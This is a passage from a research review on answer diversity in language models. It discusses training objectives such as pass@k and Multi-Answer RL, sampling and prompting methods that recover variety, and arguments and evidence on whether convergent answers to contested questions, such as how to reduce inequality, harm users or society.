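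Before that point, pass@k gives both viewpoints the same weight. In the earlier example, with acceptable answers at 40 and 20 per cent, their shares would go through the same values as under ordinary training, but at a different speed. Since the weight with k = 8 is only 0.013 at the start, training would almost stop before the ratio of the two shares had changed much. Pass@k would therefore preserve some variety because it changes the model little, but it wouldn't favour the less common answer.

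The result changes if people disagree about what counts as a pass. Pass@k then rewards variety, because no single answer satisfies everyone. For example, each test might use one randomly chosen survey respondent, who accepts only the policy they prefer, while the model answers with a single letter. With one attempt, the model does best by always choosing the minimum wage, which satisfies 55 per cent of respondents. With eight independent attempts, it does best by choosing the minimum wage about 35 per cent of the time, education 25 per cent, a basic income 22 per cent and the tax cut 17 per cent.

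For rewards that aren't simply pass or fail, a related objective is max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces its development and proposes an advantage estimate that averages zero, to make training more stable. Max@k would not reliably preserve a second viewpoint either. If every education essay scores 0.80 and every minimum-wage essay scores 0.75, adding a minimum-wage essay to a set that already has an education essay can't raise the set's highest reward.

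### Several answers in one response

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues train a model to list several answers in a single response. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, has the model reason about the alternatives together and then write K different answers. For a set of accepted answers Y*, the reward is the number of listed answers that belong to it:

R = Σ 1[a_i ∈ Y*]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A separate formatting reward discourages duplicates. Unlike pass@k training, this reward continues to rise after the first correct answer if the accepted set contains others.

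A second version also has the model state its confidence q_i in each answer, and subtracts the average squared error:

(1/K) Σ (q_i − 1[a_i ∈ Y*])²

If an answer is correct with probability P and the model gives it confidence q, the expected error is P(1 − q)² + (1 − P)q². This is lowest at q = P, so the model does best by stating the true probability. In the paper's medical example, the model lists tuberculosis with confidence 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis with 0.3 each. If the first two diagnoses were accepted and the third was not, the reward would be 2 minus an average error of 0.31, or 1.69.

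Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset that pairs each patient's symptoms with a set of plausible diagnoses. They compared a single list of three diagnoses with three separate answers from a model trained to give one diagnosis. "Coverage" here means the share of the three answers that are correct, not the share of accepted diagnoses that the model finds.

| Training and prompt | Coverage | Top-1 accuracy | Tokens for three answers |
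|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one answer, asked for one at a time | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Trained for one answer, asked for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Trained for a list, asked for a list | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |

Coverage rose from 0.62 to 0.79 with Multi-Answer RL, while top-1 accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The list format may explain this drop, because asking the single-answer model for a list lowered its top-1 accuracy by the same amount. The single-answer model's top-1 accuracy is measured on a randomly chosen answer, so it should equal average coverage. It was 0.50 while coverage was 0.62, which suggests that the researchers applied different standards for a correct diagnosis to the two measures.

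The list-trained model also gave more varied answers. Ten of its lists, with 30 diagnoses in total, contained about eight different conditions on average, while 30 separate answers from the other model contained about four. Adding the confidence term reduced the calibration error of the first diagnosis from 0.16 to 0.01, with coverage of 0.77.

Results differed on the other tasks. On short programming problems, training for lists raised the average number of correct programs among three from 0.98 to 1.35 and top-1 accuracy from 0.29 to 0.49. On trivia questions with some of the evidence removed, the stated confidences tended to add up to 1 even though the correct answer appeared in fewer than 30 per cent of the lists.

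None of these tasks concerns values. To use the method on a political question, a developer would have to decide which answers belong in Y*. They could treat each survey respondent's choice as the accepted answer for one training example. A perfectly trained model would then list the minimum wage, education and a basic income with confidences of 0.55, 0.20 and 0.15. This would show users how opinion is divided, but a list of three would always leave out the tax cut.

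### Rewarding one response for several perspectives

Fu and colleagues apply a set-level reward to social and moral questions. Their Overton Pluralistic RL rewards a response for covering a list of reference perspectives.

The perspectives come from ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations paired with relevant values, rights and duties. A language model wrote the perspectives and people reviewed them. In more than half of about 31,000 situations, the researchers found perspectives that repeated the same idea under different names. They removed the duplicates with an embedding model and a judge model. Where only three or four perspectives remained, they added machine-written ones that people had checked. The final dataset has 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each.

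Fu and colleagues first fine-tuned small models on 16,000 example responses, each containing a list of perspectives and a readable summary. They then trained them with GRPO on 12,000 situations. The reward has three parts:

- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5, depends on the share of reference perspectives that the response matches.
- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3, depends on the share of the response's own perspectives that are distinct from one another.
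- **Format**, worth up to 0.2, depends on whether the response follows the required structure.

Fu and colleagues match a generated perspective to a reference only if each is the other's best match and their similarity passes a threshold. They then remove both and repeat the process with those that remain. This prevents several versions of "this violates property rights" from all matching the same reference, which could happen if each generated perspective were simply matched to its most similar reference. The method also masks common words from the prompt, which would otherwise make unrelated perspectives look alike.

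The table compares trained models with models explicitly prompted to give several perspectives. The first score is an entailment classifier's average probability, as a percentage, that a response expresses a reference perspective. The other scores come from OP-Bench, a separate benchmark with a different judge, where higher scores mean that responses represent more viewpoints.

| Model | Dataset's own test | OP-Bench, all questions | OP-Bench, political questions |
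|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 | 0.258 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 | 0.273 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 | 0.363 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 | 0.376 |

Training improved both small models on every measure. They beat GPT-5.4 on the dataset's own test but not on OP-Bench, which suggests that part of their advantage came from learning the kinds of perspective that ValuePrism contains. The 3B model gained only 0.015 on political questions.

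The reward depends heavily on accurate matching. On situations with five reference perspectives, the trained 3B model scored 54.6, but only 39.4 when trained without one-to-one matching. Removing the uniqueness reward barely changed coverage, but responses kept getting longer as the model added repetitive perspectives that might match a reference. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage reduced the score to 43.7.

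Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may favour the values of majority groups. The reward could make this bias hard to correct, because adding a defensible view that is missing from the reference list doesn't increase a response's coverage score. It doesn't increase the uniqueness score either if the response's perspectives are already distinct.

A model can also discuss several values but make the same recommendation every time. Its responses about inequality could cover fairness, economic freedom and the duty to help low earners, yet always recommend the minimum wage. The similarity score measures whether each perspective resembles a reference, but not whether the response gives the strongest case for it or treats it fairly in the summary. A developer who wanted users to see competing policies would need to include those policies in the reference list, with good arguments for each.

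## What prompting and sampling can recover

A model that recommends the minimum wage 99 per cent of the time may still be able to write a good essay arguing for the tax cut. Users and providers can try to get such answers without retraining the model, either by sampling tokens differently or by changing the request. Changing the request has worked better so far.

### Temperature and min-p

Raising the sampling temperature makes unusual recommendations more likely, but it also makes senseless tokens more likely throughout the essay.

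Suppose an essay's recommendation depends on one token, where the model gives the minimum wage 99 per cent and the other three options share the rest equally. At each of the essay's 300 tokens, one sensible token has a probability of 99.99 per cent, and 10,000 senseless ones share the remaining 0.01 per cent. Raising the temperature then has these effects:

| Temperature | Essays for the minimum wage | Senseless tokens per essay |
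|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 97% | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 94% | 13 |
| 2 | 85% | 150 |

By the time the other positions appear in even 6 per cent of essays, every essay contains about 13 pieces of nonsense.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a study of 14 real models. The study tested whether a token was a reasonable next step by making the model use it, letting the model finish the text, and having a judge model rate the result. Reasonable tokens appeared far down the model's ranking, mixed with unreasonable ones, so any cutoff that kept all the reasonable tokens would also admit bad ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

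Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, usually 0.05 to 0.1. The cutoff therefore rises when the model is more confident. In one of their examples, the model completes a sentence about rainbows and the refraction of light. Raising the temperature to 3 lowers the probability of "light" from 98.3 to 34.4 per cent. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is then 3.44 per cent, which leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

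Min-p sampling protects fluency only up to a point. With min-p, Mistral 7B solved 35 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.7 and 18 per cent at 1.5. With temperature alone, it solved none at 1.5.

Min-p can also remove the rarer positions. In the worked example at a temperature of 2, the minimum wage has a probability of 85 per cent, so a fraction of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 8.5 per cent. The other options, at about 5 per cent each, fall below it, so the model would recommend the minimum wage every time. They would pass the cutoff only above a temperature of about 2.5. Mistral's accuracy with min-p fell to 6 per cent at a temperature of 2 and to zero at 3.

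Nguyen and colleagues report that people preferred min-p's output for both quality and diversity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* disputes this, citing an earlier reanalysis by two of its authors and a colleague. They found that the original evaluation had left out a third of the scores, and that the full data showed no advantage for min-p over ordinary or top-p sampling.

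These cutoffs failed even though the model had given some probability to usable openings that normal sampling missed. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues sampled the first two tokens only from those their judge had approved, embedding diversity averaged 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff, although results varied widely between prompts. This method needs a judge to check each candidate token, and the researchers tested it on tasks such as story writing and naming American states, not on political or moral positions.

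### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias in human ratings, propose changing the request instead. Their prompt, verbalized sampling, asks for several answers with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". A narrowed model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but even its most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes should contain several. They argue that this distribution can approximate the one the model learned in pretraining, but their proof assumes that the trained model reports those probabilities accurately.

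They tested the prompt on models from several companies, collecting 30 answers to each creative-writing request. Each table cell gives the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage, followed by human annotators' average rating, from 1 to 4, of how different pairs of answers were. For each task, the annotators rated answers from one model.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
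| One answer at a time | 11.4, 1.90 | 22.2, 2.74 | 30.0, 1.83 |
| A plain list of five | 18.3, 2.07 | 29.6, 2.76 | 58.8, 2.93 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9, 2.39 | 34.7, 3.06 | 62.5, 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling raised embedding distance by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, annotators saw almost no benefit from a plain list, so the request for probabilities may matter more there. Verbalized sampling slightly lowered a judge model's quality scores, by 0.9 to 2.8 points. Asking the model to reason first further increased variety in poems and stories.

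Verbalized sampling does not always do better than asking for a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, its coverage was 89.8 per cent with a plain request for all the answers and 68.6 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Much of this gap came from putting the instruction in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions to the model, since a plain request placed there reached 68.1 per cent.

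One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments resembles a test of distributional pluralism. Models played people in conversations where someone tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, and the researchers compared their donations with those of real participants. The simulated group became more realistic, as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions averaged 0.39 with ordinary prompting, 0.29 with a plain list and 0.20 with the better version of verbalized sampling. A small model fine-tuned on the human conversations reached 0.12. However, the models were hardly better at predicting what each person would give, with the average error for individual conversations falling only from 0.649 to 0.625.

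For the inequality question, a provider could have the model list all four options with probabilities, then draw one to show the user. If the model stated the survey's proportions, users would see the options in those proportions. But the trained model also generates the probabilities, so they could favour the minimum wage as heavily as its ordinary answers do.

### Rewording a request for metaphors

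Jiang and colleagues, who reported the similarity of models' answers in *Artificial Hivemind*, also tried min-p. With it, 81 per cent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. They concluded that developers need more general solutions in training.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* gives three reasons to reject this conclusion. The failure of one sampling method is no evidence that other methods or prompts would fail. Jiang and colleagues did not show that any change to training would help. And min-p's failure would be informative only if min-p normally increased variety, but the reanalysis of its human ratings did not find that it did. Experiments such as those on DARLING and Spectrum Tuning show that training can help, but not that it is the only remedy.

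The researchers then reworded the request for a metaphor in five preset ways. One only added the word "creative". Another told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and a third asked it to work out what most language models would write and choose something else. They collected 50 answers from each of 15 models for each wording and each of 12 topics.

All five wordings raised the average effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary. The poet prompt raised it most, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models together. The poet prompt also produced the shortest answers, so longer answers cannot explain this increase.

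The evidence that rewording prompts produces new ideas is weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. Some of these answers may contain original metaphors that fit no simple label, and others may be muddled. The researchers did not assess quality, so the experiment shows that prompts can change the usual measures of variety but does not show whether the extra variety is worth having.

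### Asking for different arguments

Kim and colleagues tested a diversity prompt on contested public questions. For each *New York Times* debate, they asked each model to write as many essays as there were human contributors, all in one response, and to vary the central claims, supporting arguments and structure as widely as possible.

The share of unique main arguments ranged from 45 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 82 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 65.3 per cent for people, so the models could write essays with different main arguments when asked. These shares were calculated within each model's own essays and are not directly comparable with the earlier 3.4 per cent, which came from comparing the typical arguments of five different models.

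Each model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, from 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 55 per cent for Gemini. Together the five models covered 73.9 per cent, including 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8 per cent of those made by one person. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models now produced the argument for better education about hand washing, which none had produced by default. Only one produced the argument that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

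Covering half of the human arguments may be a better result than it seems, because a second human panel of similar size might have covered fewer. In samples of at most five writers, only about 35 per cent of human arguments matched another writer's. The editors' choice of contributors probably lowered that percentage, so a fair benchmark would need a separately chosen panel.

Between 40 and 52 per cent of each model's diversified arguments matched none of the human ones, compared with 23 per cent of the default arguments. In the longer *Boston Review* forums, the figure for all the models' diversified arguments together was 72 per cent. An unmatched argument may still be good, because the average *New York Times* debate had only about five contributors. One model argued that Americans are careful about hygiene at home but dangerously careless in public, which some people surely believe. Other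 additions may be contrived, produced only because the model was prompted for another answer. Kim and colleagues' automatic evaluators compared shared arguments with unique ones, rather than matched with unmatched ones, so their scores do not show how many of the additions are useful.

The diversity prompt had less effect on how models defended a position. Among essays with the same main argument, the share of unique supporting points rose from 9.1 to 22.9 per cent, still well below the 41.0 per cent in human essays. When the researchers gave the same model the main argument, biography and tone of different writers, only 18.4 per cent of supporting points were unique. The models also remained more cautious than people. With the diversity prompt, 66.4 per cent of their essays on two-sided questions took a strong stance, compared with 63.4 per cent by default and 76.1 per cent of human essays.

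### Available answers and default answers

These results seem to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion from Olmo 3 that training builds the narrowing into a model's weights and that changes at inference alone cannot repair it. But the researchers only suppressed the model's written reasoning and did not ask it for varied answers.

A policy has a separate distribution of answers for every prompt. If x is the plain inequality question, π(y | x) may put 99 per cent of its probability on the minimum wage. If x′ asks for several competing recommendations, π(y | x′) may cover all four. The same weights produce both distributions, so training can make the default answer narrow without making the alternatives unavailable. Temperature and min-p only adjust the probabilities for the original prompt, whereas a new prompt produces a different distribution. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a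 way to produce variety on demand and is unrelated to the PRISM set of contested topics, cites the Olmo 3 study only for the claim that data and weights, as well as decoding choices, can shape the loss of diversity.

Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling increased variety after each of supervised tuning, RLHF and RLVR, which suggests that some alternatives survive each stage, though others may not. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained towards one side of a value question increasingly chose that side even when prompted to follow the opposite principle. Kim and colleagues' models may have missed human arguments because they lost them in training, never learned them, or needed a different prompt to produce them. Researchers could narrow down the cause by giving every Olmo 3 checkpoint the same diversity prompts and counting the positions in the answers.

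The range of answers a model can write on request also matters little to people who never ask for it. Suppose 5 per cent of users ask the inequality question in a way that produces the survey's proportions, while the rest ask plainly and get the minimum wage as the answer 99 per cent of the time. Overall, 97 per cent of answers would still recommend the minimum wage.

Providers could change this without retraining by rewriting requests or adding standing instructions. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several possible techniques, including String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings to vary the answers. Providers could give different users different answers or show everyone a list, though a list makes the response longer and, judging by the story-writing results, might slightly weaken each answer.

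## Whether narrowing is a harm or a legitimate convergence

It is harmless for a model to give everyone the same answer to a sum. Narrowing on open-ended questions might be partly harmless too, if training discards bad answers and keeps good ones. Restoring the lost variety would then also restore mistakes. But training might also discard defensible answers because they were rare, or because a judge scored them slightly lower.

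### Several views in one longer answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing poor answers and combining several views into one longer response. They compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests, many of them for advice. They also tested the base model with a prompt containing instructions and three sample exchanges. Each model answered every question five times.

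GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Similarity in the table is the share of distinct word stems that two answers to the same question have in common.

| Questions and model | Helpfulness | Similarity | Length relative to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial, base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Controversial, base with samples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| Controversial, chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 11.1 |
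| Open-ended, base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Open-ended, base with samples | 4.34 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Open-ended, chat | 4.94 | 0.34 | 3.7 |

The chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's, but they were also better and much longer. To find out what was missing, the researchers had GPT-4 judge how much of each base answer's content was covered by the chat model's answer to the same request. The base answers with the most uncovered content, including one that was a block of data code, tended to be the least helpful.

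GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly said yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides and was more consistent in its stance across its five answers. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. Some of the variety that Karouzos and colleagues found missing from Olmo 3's answers on contested topics may likewise now appear within each answer.

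The weak point is the definition of a useful answer. As with Olmo 3, a judge may give a good argument low marks because it is badly written, so its loss could be mistaken for quality control. The base model's average of 2.21 also suggests that it wrote few good answers to the controversial questions, which leaves little chance of detecting the loss of one. The version with sample exchanges is a fairer comparison, and the chat model covered more of its content. But the prompt for that version asked for well-structured and socially responsible answers, which could have made the two models more alike.

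A further experiment tested whether prompting could make the base model write like the chat model. The prompt included sample answers from the chat model and a summary of the answer to imitate. On the open-ended requests, the closest of the base model's five attempts had an average similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's answer, compared with 0.34 between two answers from the chat model. The base model can therefore produce much the same answers as the chat model. Showing that nothing was lost would require evidence that the chat model can still produce the base model's good answers.

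Lake and colleagues found no sign that training had systematically suppressed particular viewpoints. They caution that they tested models of at most seven billion parameters, on two sets of English questions, and did not look for views that the base model lacked. They also do not claim that models handle disagreement well in high-stakes settings.

Answers can also present both sides and still all reach the same conclusion. GPT-4 might label every essay on inequality "both" even if they all ended by recommending the minimum wage, so researchers would have to record the final recommendation separately. Covering both sides is also not always a virtue, since one of the controversial questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

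### Better-supported answers and pooled judgement

Some moral answers have much better support than others. A model that defended slavery as often as historical texts do would be more varied than one that always condemned it, but it would be worse. A moral position can fail because it depends on false claims, on applying principles inconsistently or on ignoring some of the people it affects. Training that removes such positions narrows a model's answers for a good reason, and making the answers match those of a surveyed population would bring some of these positions back.

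This argument justifies removing bad answers, but rarely keeping only one answer. All four options for reducing inequality could pass those tests. The people who define the rewards may also mistake their own values for better-supported ones. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that RLHF favours the values and language of dominant social groups, and locks in norms from a particular time and place.

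Survey data show why it is hard to tell whose values post-training favours. In their paper on pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. After post-training, Gemma 7B's distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan, from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States and from 0.35 to 0.51 for Germany. The distance between the Japanese and American answers was only 0.26. GPT-3 moved much less, but neither model moved closer to any of the three populations. A model that nearly always picks one option will be far from any population whose answers are divided, even if that option is the most popular one in a particular country.

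A stronger case for convergence comes from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of people, n, vote on it. Each person is right with probability p, and their votes are independent, so knowing that one person is wrong says nothing about whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

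If p is above one half, this probability rises with n and approaches 1. When each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 people is right 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse, and when each person is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

A reward model pools thousands of judgements, and training can make a language model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. If every condition of Condorcet's jury theorem held, that would be a sensible response to the evidence, because a clear majority would almost certainly be right. But some questions, such as how much inequality matters, may have no correct answer. On factual questions, people often get their information from the same parties and newspapers, so they tend to make the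 same errors.

Even partial copying does great damage. Suppose some of the 101 voters repeat the answer of one source, which is right 60 per cent of the time, like everyone else:

| Voters who copy the source | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 30 | 61% |
| 51 | 60% |

With 30 copiers, voting is barely better than asking one person. Polling several models may not help either. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) warns that a population simulated from several models "is not several populations". So when the five models in Kim and colleagues' study made the same argument about cleanliness, their agreement was weaker evidence for it than agreement among five independent people would have been.

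People can also converge by finding terms they all accept, even if none of them was wrong. Sorensen and colleagues describe a language model that DeepMind trained to write consensus statements, which people preferred to any individual's statement. This supports convergence on a common text, but the model started from the participants' views, and a model that has already discarded some of those views has less to build a consensus from.

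Supporters of convergence can also object that a lottery over views does not serve the individual user. A person who asks how to reduce inequality wants a good answer, not a 10 per cent chance of hearing about the tax cut. Someone who asked twice might get contradictory recommendations without knowing why. This objection is strong if one answer is better than the others, but if they are equally good, a random choice leaves the user no worse off on average and keeps more views in circulation across many users. A clear account of the main options would usually serve the individual better than a lottery or a fixed recommendation.

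### Disagreement among careful people

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked why people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree. He called the causes the burdens of judgement, and most of them apply to the inequality question. The evidence on how minimum wages affect employment is complex and conflicting. People who agree that both jobs and pay matter may weigh them differently. Concepts such as fairness are vague, and a person's experience of work affects how they apply them. Some considerations are too different in kind to compare on a common scale, and no society can make room for every value.

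Reasonable disagreement, in Rawls's sense, doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake, so training a model to give only one side's answer doesn't correct an error. But Rawls distinguished it from disagreement caused by prejudice, ignorance or self-interest, and survey results mix the two. A 10 per cent minority might have thought harder than the majority or might have misunderstood the question.

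Rawls was mainly concerned with how citizens may use political power over one another, whereas a chatbot's user is free to ignore its advice. His argument also does not require a model to vary its answers. Always explaining why careful people disagree would respect the burdens of judgement better than giving a confident recommendation chosen at random.

John Stuart Mill gave a different reason to preserve minority views. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a silenced opinion may be true, and that even a mistaken one often contains part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. An essay for the tax cut might be wrong about its overall effect on inequality but right that some taxes discourage hiring. Mill added that people who never hear a true belief challenged come to hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it, and eventually forget what it means.

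If a model seldom recommends a tax cut, economists can still publish the case for one, so the model has not silenced anyone. Mill's arguments apply most directly to people who rely on the model instead of reading those economists. They may never see the case for a tax cut, or may see it only in a sentence that introduces its rebuttal. Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, and a balanced summary can mention every view without meeting that standard.

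He also doesn't argue that every view deserves equal time. Repeating a refuted claim in a quarter of answers would mislead many people, when a good explanation of the error could provide the same benefit.

### Errors shared by everyone who asks

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

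In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or buy a ranking from an algorithm. The evaluators at different firms make independent errors, but both firms get the same ranking from the algorithm. If both use it, the second firm has to hire the next candidate on a list whose errors may already have led the first firm to a poor choice.

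Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's evaluators put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order, the average value of a hire is:

| What the firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
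|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, they average 6.18 instead of 6.21. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions on the errors, however good the human evaluators are, there is always a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The result also depends on competition for the same candidates, whereas two people can read the same essay about inequality without competing for it. The closest parallel is a group of towns that ask a model which policy to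 try. If all of them adopt a higher minimum wage, none will learn whether job training would have worked better.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the receiving end. They measured how often every system fails the same person, divided by how often this would happen if the systems failed independently:

H = P(all systems fail the person) / [ P(system 1 fails) × … × P(system k fails) ]

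If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly refuse one applicant in a thousand. If they all wrongly refuse the same people, that rises to one in ten, a hundred times as many, so H is 100.

Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models to make different predictions from census and credit records. Models trained on the same people's records were generally wrong about more of the same people than models trained on separate samples. Their accuracy was nearly identical, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. In an image task, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than those built on a shared model. The researchers suggest that the shared model's broader training data may have kept the models built on it from learning the same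 quirks of a small dataset.

These experiments used simple classifiers, not chatbots, but they help to separate how often errors occur from whether everyone gets the same ones. Suppose a million people ask a model a question that it has a 10 per cent chance of getting wrong. If each answer fails independently, about 100,000 people get a wrong answer. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 10 per cent chance that all million get a wrong one. The expected number of wrong answers is the same in both cases. The shared error is more dangerous if people normally catch mistakes by comparing answers, because everyone they ask will have heard the same thing. But a developer who discovers it can correct it for everyone at once.

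### Effects on what people write and think

These arguments matter more if people adopt what models tell them. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, asked 38 writers to write 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, a base model, and a third with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. When a writer using a model pressed a key, it offered five ways to continue the text.

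The two assistants supplied similar shares of the text, about 36 per cent for GPT-3 and 32 per cent for InstructGPT. A language model summarised each essay as a list of key points. The researchers compared these points by word overlap and clustered them to count the unique ones.

| Writing condition | Similarity of key points | Unique key points |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.1536 | 79.2% |
| With GPT-3 | 0.1578 | 77.9% |
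| With InstructGPT | 0.1660 | 73.8% |

Only InstructGPT had a statistically significant effect. Essays written with it were about 8 per cent more similar to one another than essays people wrote alone. The percentage of unique points depends on how strictly the clustering defines a match, but essays written with InstructGPT had the lowest percentage at every setting the researchers tried.

The text people wrote themselves was no less diverse when they had help. The essays became more alike because InstructGPT's contributions were more alike, so the experiment shows an effect on what people submit but not on what they believe. The comparison doesn't isolate reward maximisation, because InstructGPT's other training also differed from GPT-3's.

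Later work suggests how a writer's ideas might change too. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an opinionated assistant shift from recalling ideas to judging and developing the ones it offers. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people took part in two experiments on writing about issues such as the death penalty. People who used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side expressed attitudes closer to that side in a survey afterwards. Reading the same suggestions as ordinary text had a weaker effect, and warnings about bias did not reduce the assistant's influence.

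Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that opinions shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and that people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted too. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, although the researchers had deliberately made the assistant one-sided. The experiments show that an assistant with a fixed verdict can move opinions without people noticing, but they don't show that ordinary assistants have made the public think alike.

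Conversations have had more varied effects. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a motion with a language model barely changed their opinions, while the model's stated position moved by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, usually towards neutrality. A model that changes its position when challenged is less likely to sway users towards its first answer, at least if they argue back.

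*DeliberationBench* (2026) found larger changes among 4,088 Americans. After discussing political questions with one of six models, 44 per cent said they had changed their views, and their positions moved by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers report that these changes were associated with those in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue after reading balanced material. They say noise in the data probably makes the association look weaker than it is. If people move in the same direction as they would after careful discussion, that is some evidence that the convergence is legitimate.

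The average opinion can shift without people becoming more alike. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested whether people became more alike in a study of 188 participants, some of whom talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Just after the conversation, the spread of value priorities among the chatbot users did not differ significantly from that in a comparison group. By a later measurement, it had fallen by 8 to 22 per cent in the three chatbot groups and risen by 11.5 per cent in the comparison group, so part of the gap came from that rise. The chatbot users had become more alike in how pronounced their priorities were, but the researchers found no evidence that they had converged on the same ranking of values.

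The social setting also matters. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), small groups discussed political topics using AI-suggested messages. How much an individual used the suggestions had no significant association with changes in the diversity of opinion around them (correlations of −0.05 and 0.10 for two kinds of assistant). The paper also reports that such help can reduce the sorting of people into like-minded groups.

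Giving each user an answer that suits their views would make answers less uniform across users, but it would not expose people to opposing views, as Mill wanted. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 people in which participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy and competent. Raters who supply training data may have the same tendency. If so, their choices between political essays partly reflect whether they agree with the essays, and a model trained on those choices would converge on the raters' opinions while appearing to improve in quality.

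### Three questions compared

In the fashion blogger's dilemma, nearly everyone would agree that the review should be honest, so convergence on that point is plausibly legitimate. There is much less agreement on whether the blogger should contact the brand first, return the dress or decline to write about it. An answer could correctly rule out deception and still choose arbitrarily among the honest options.

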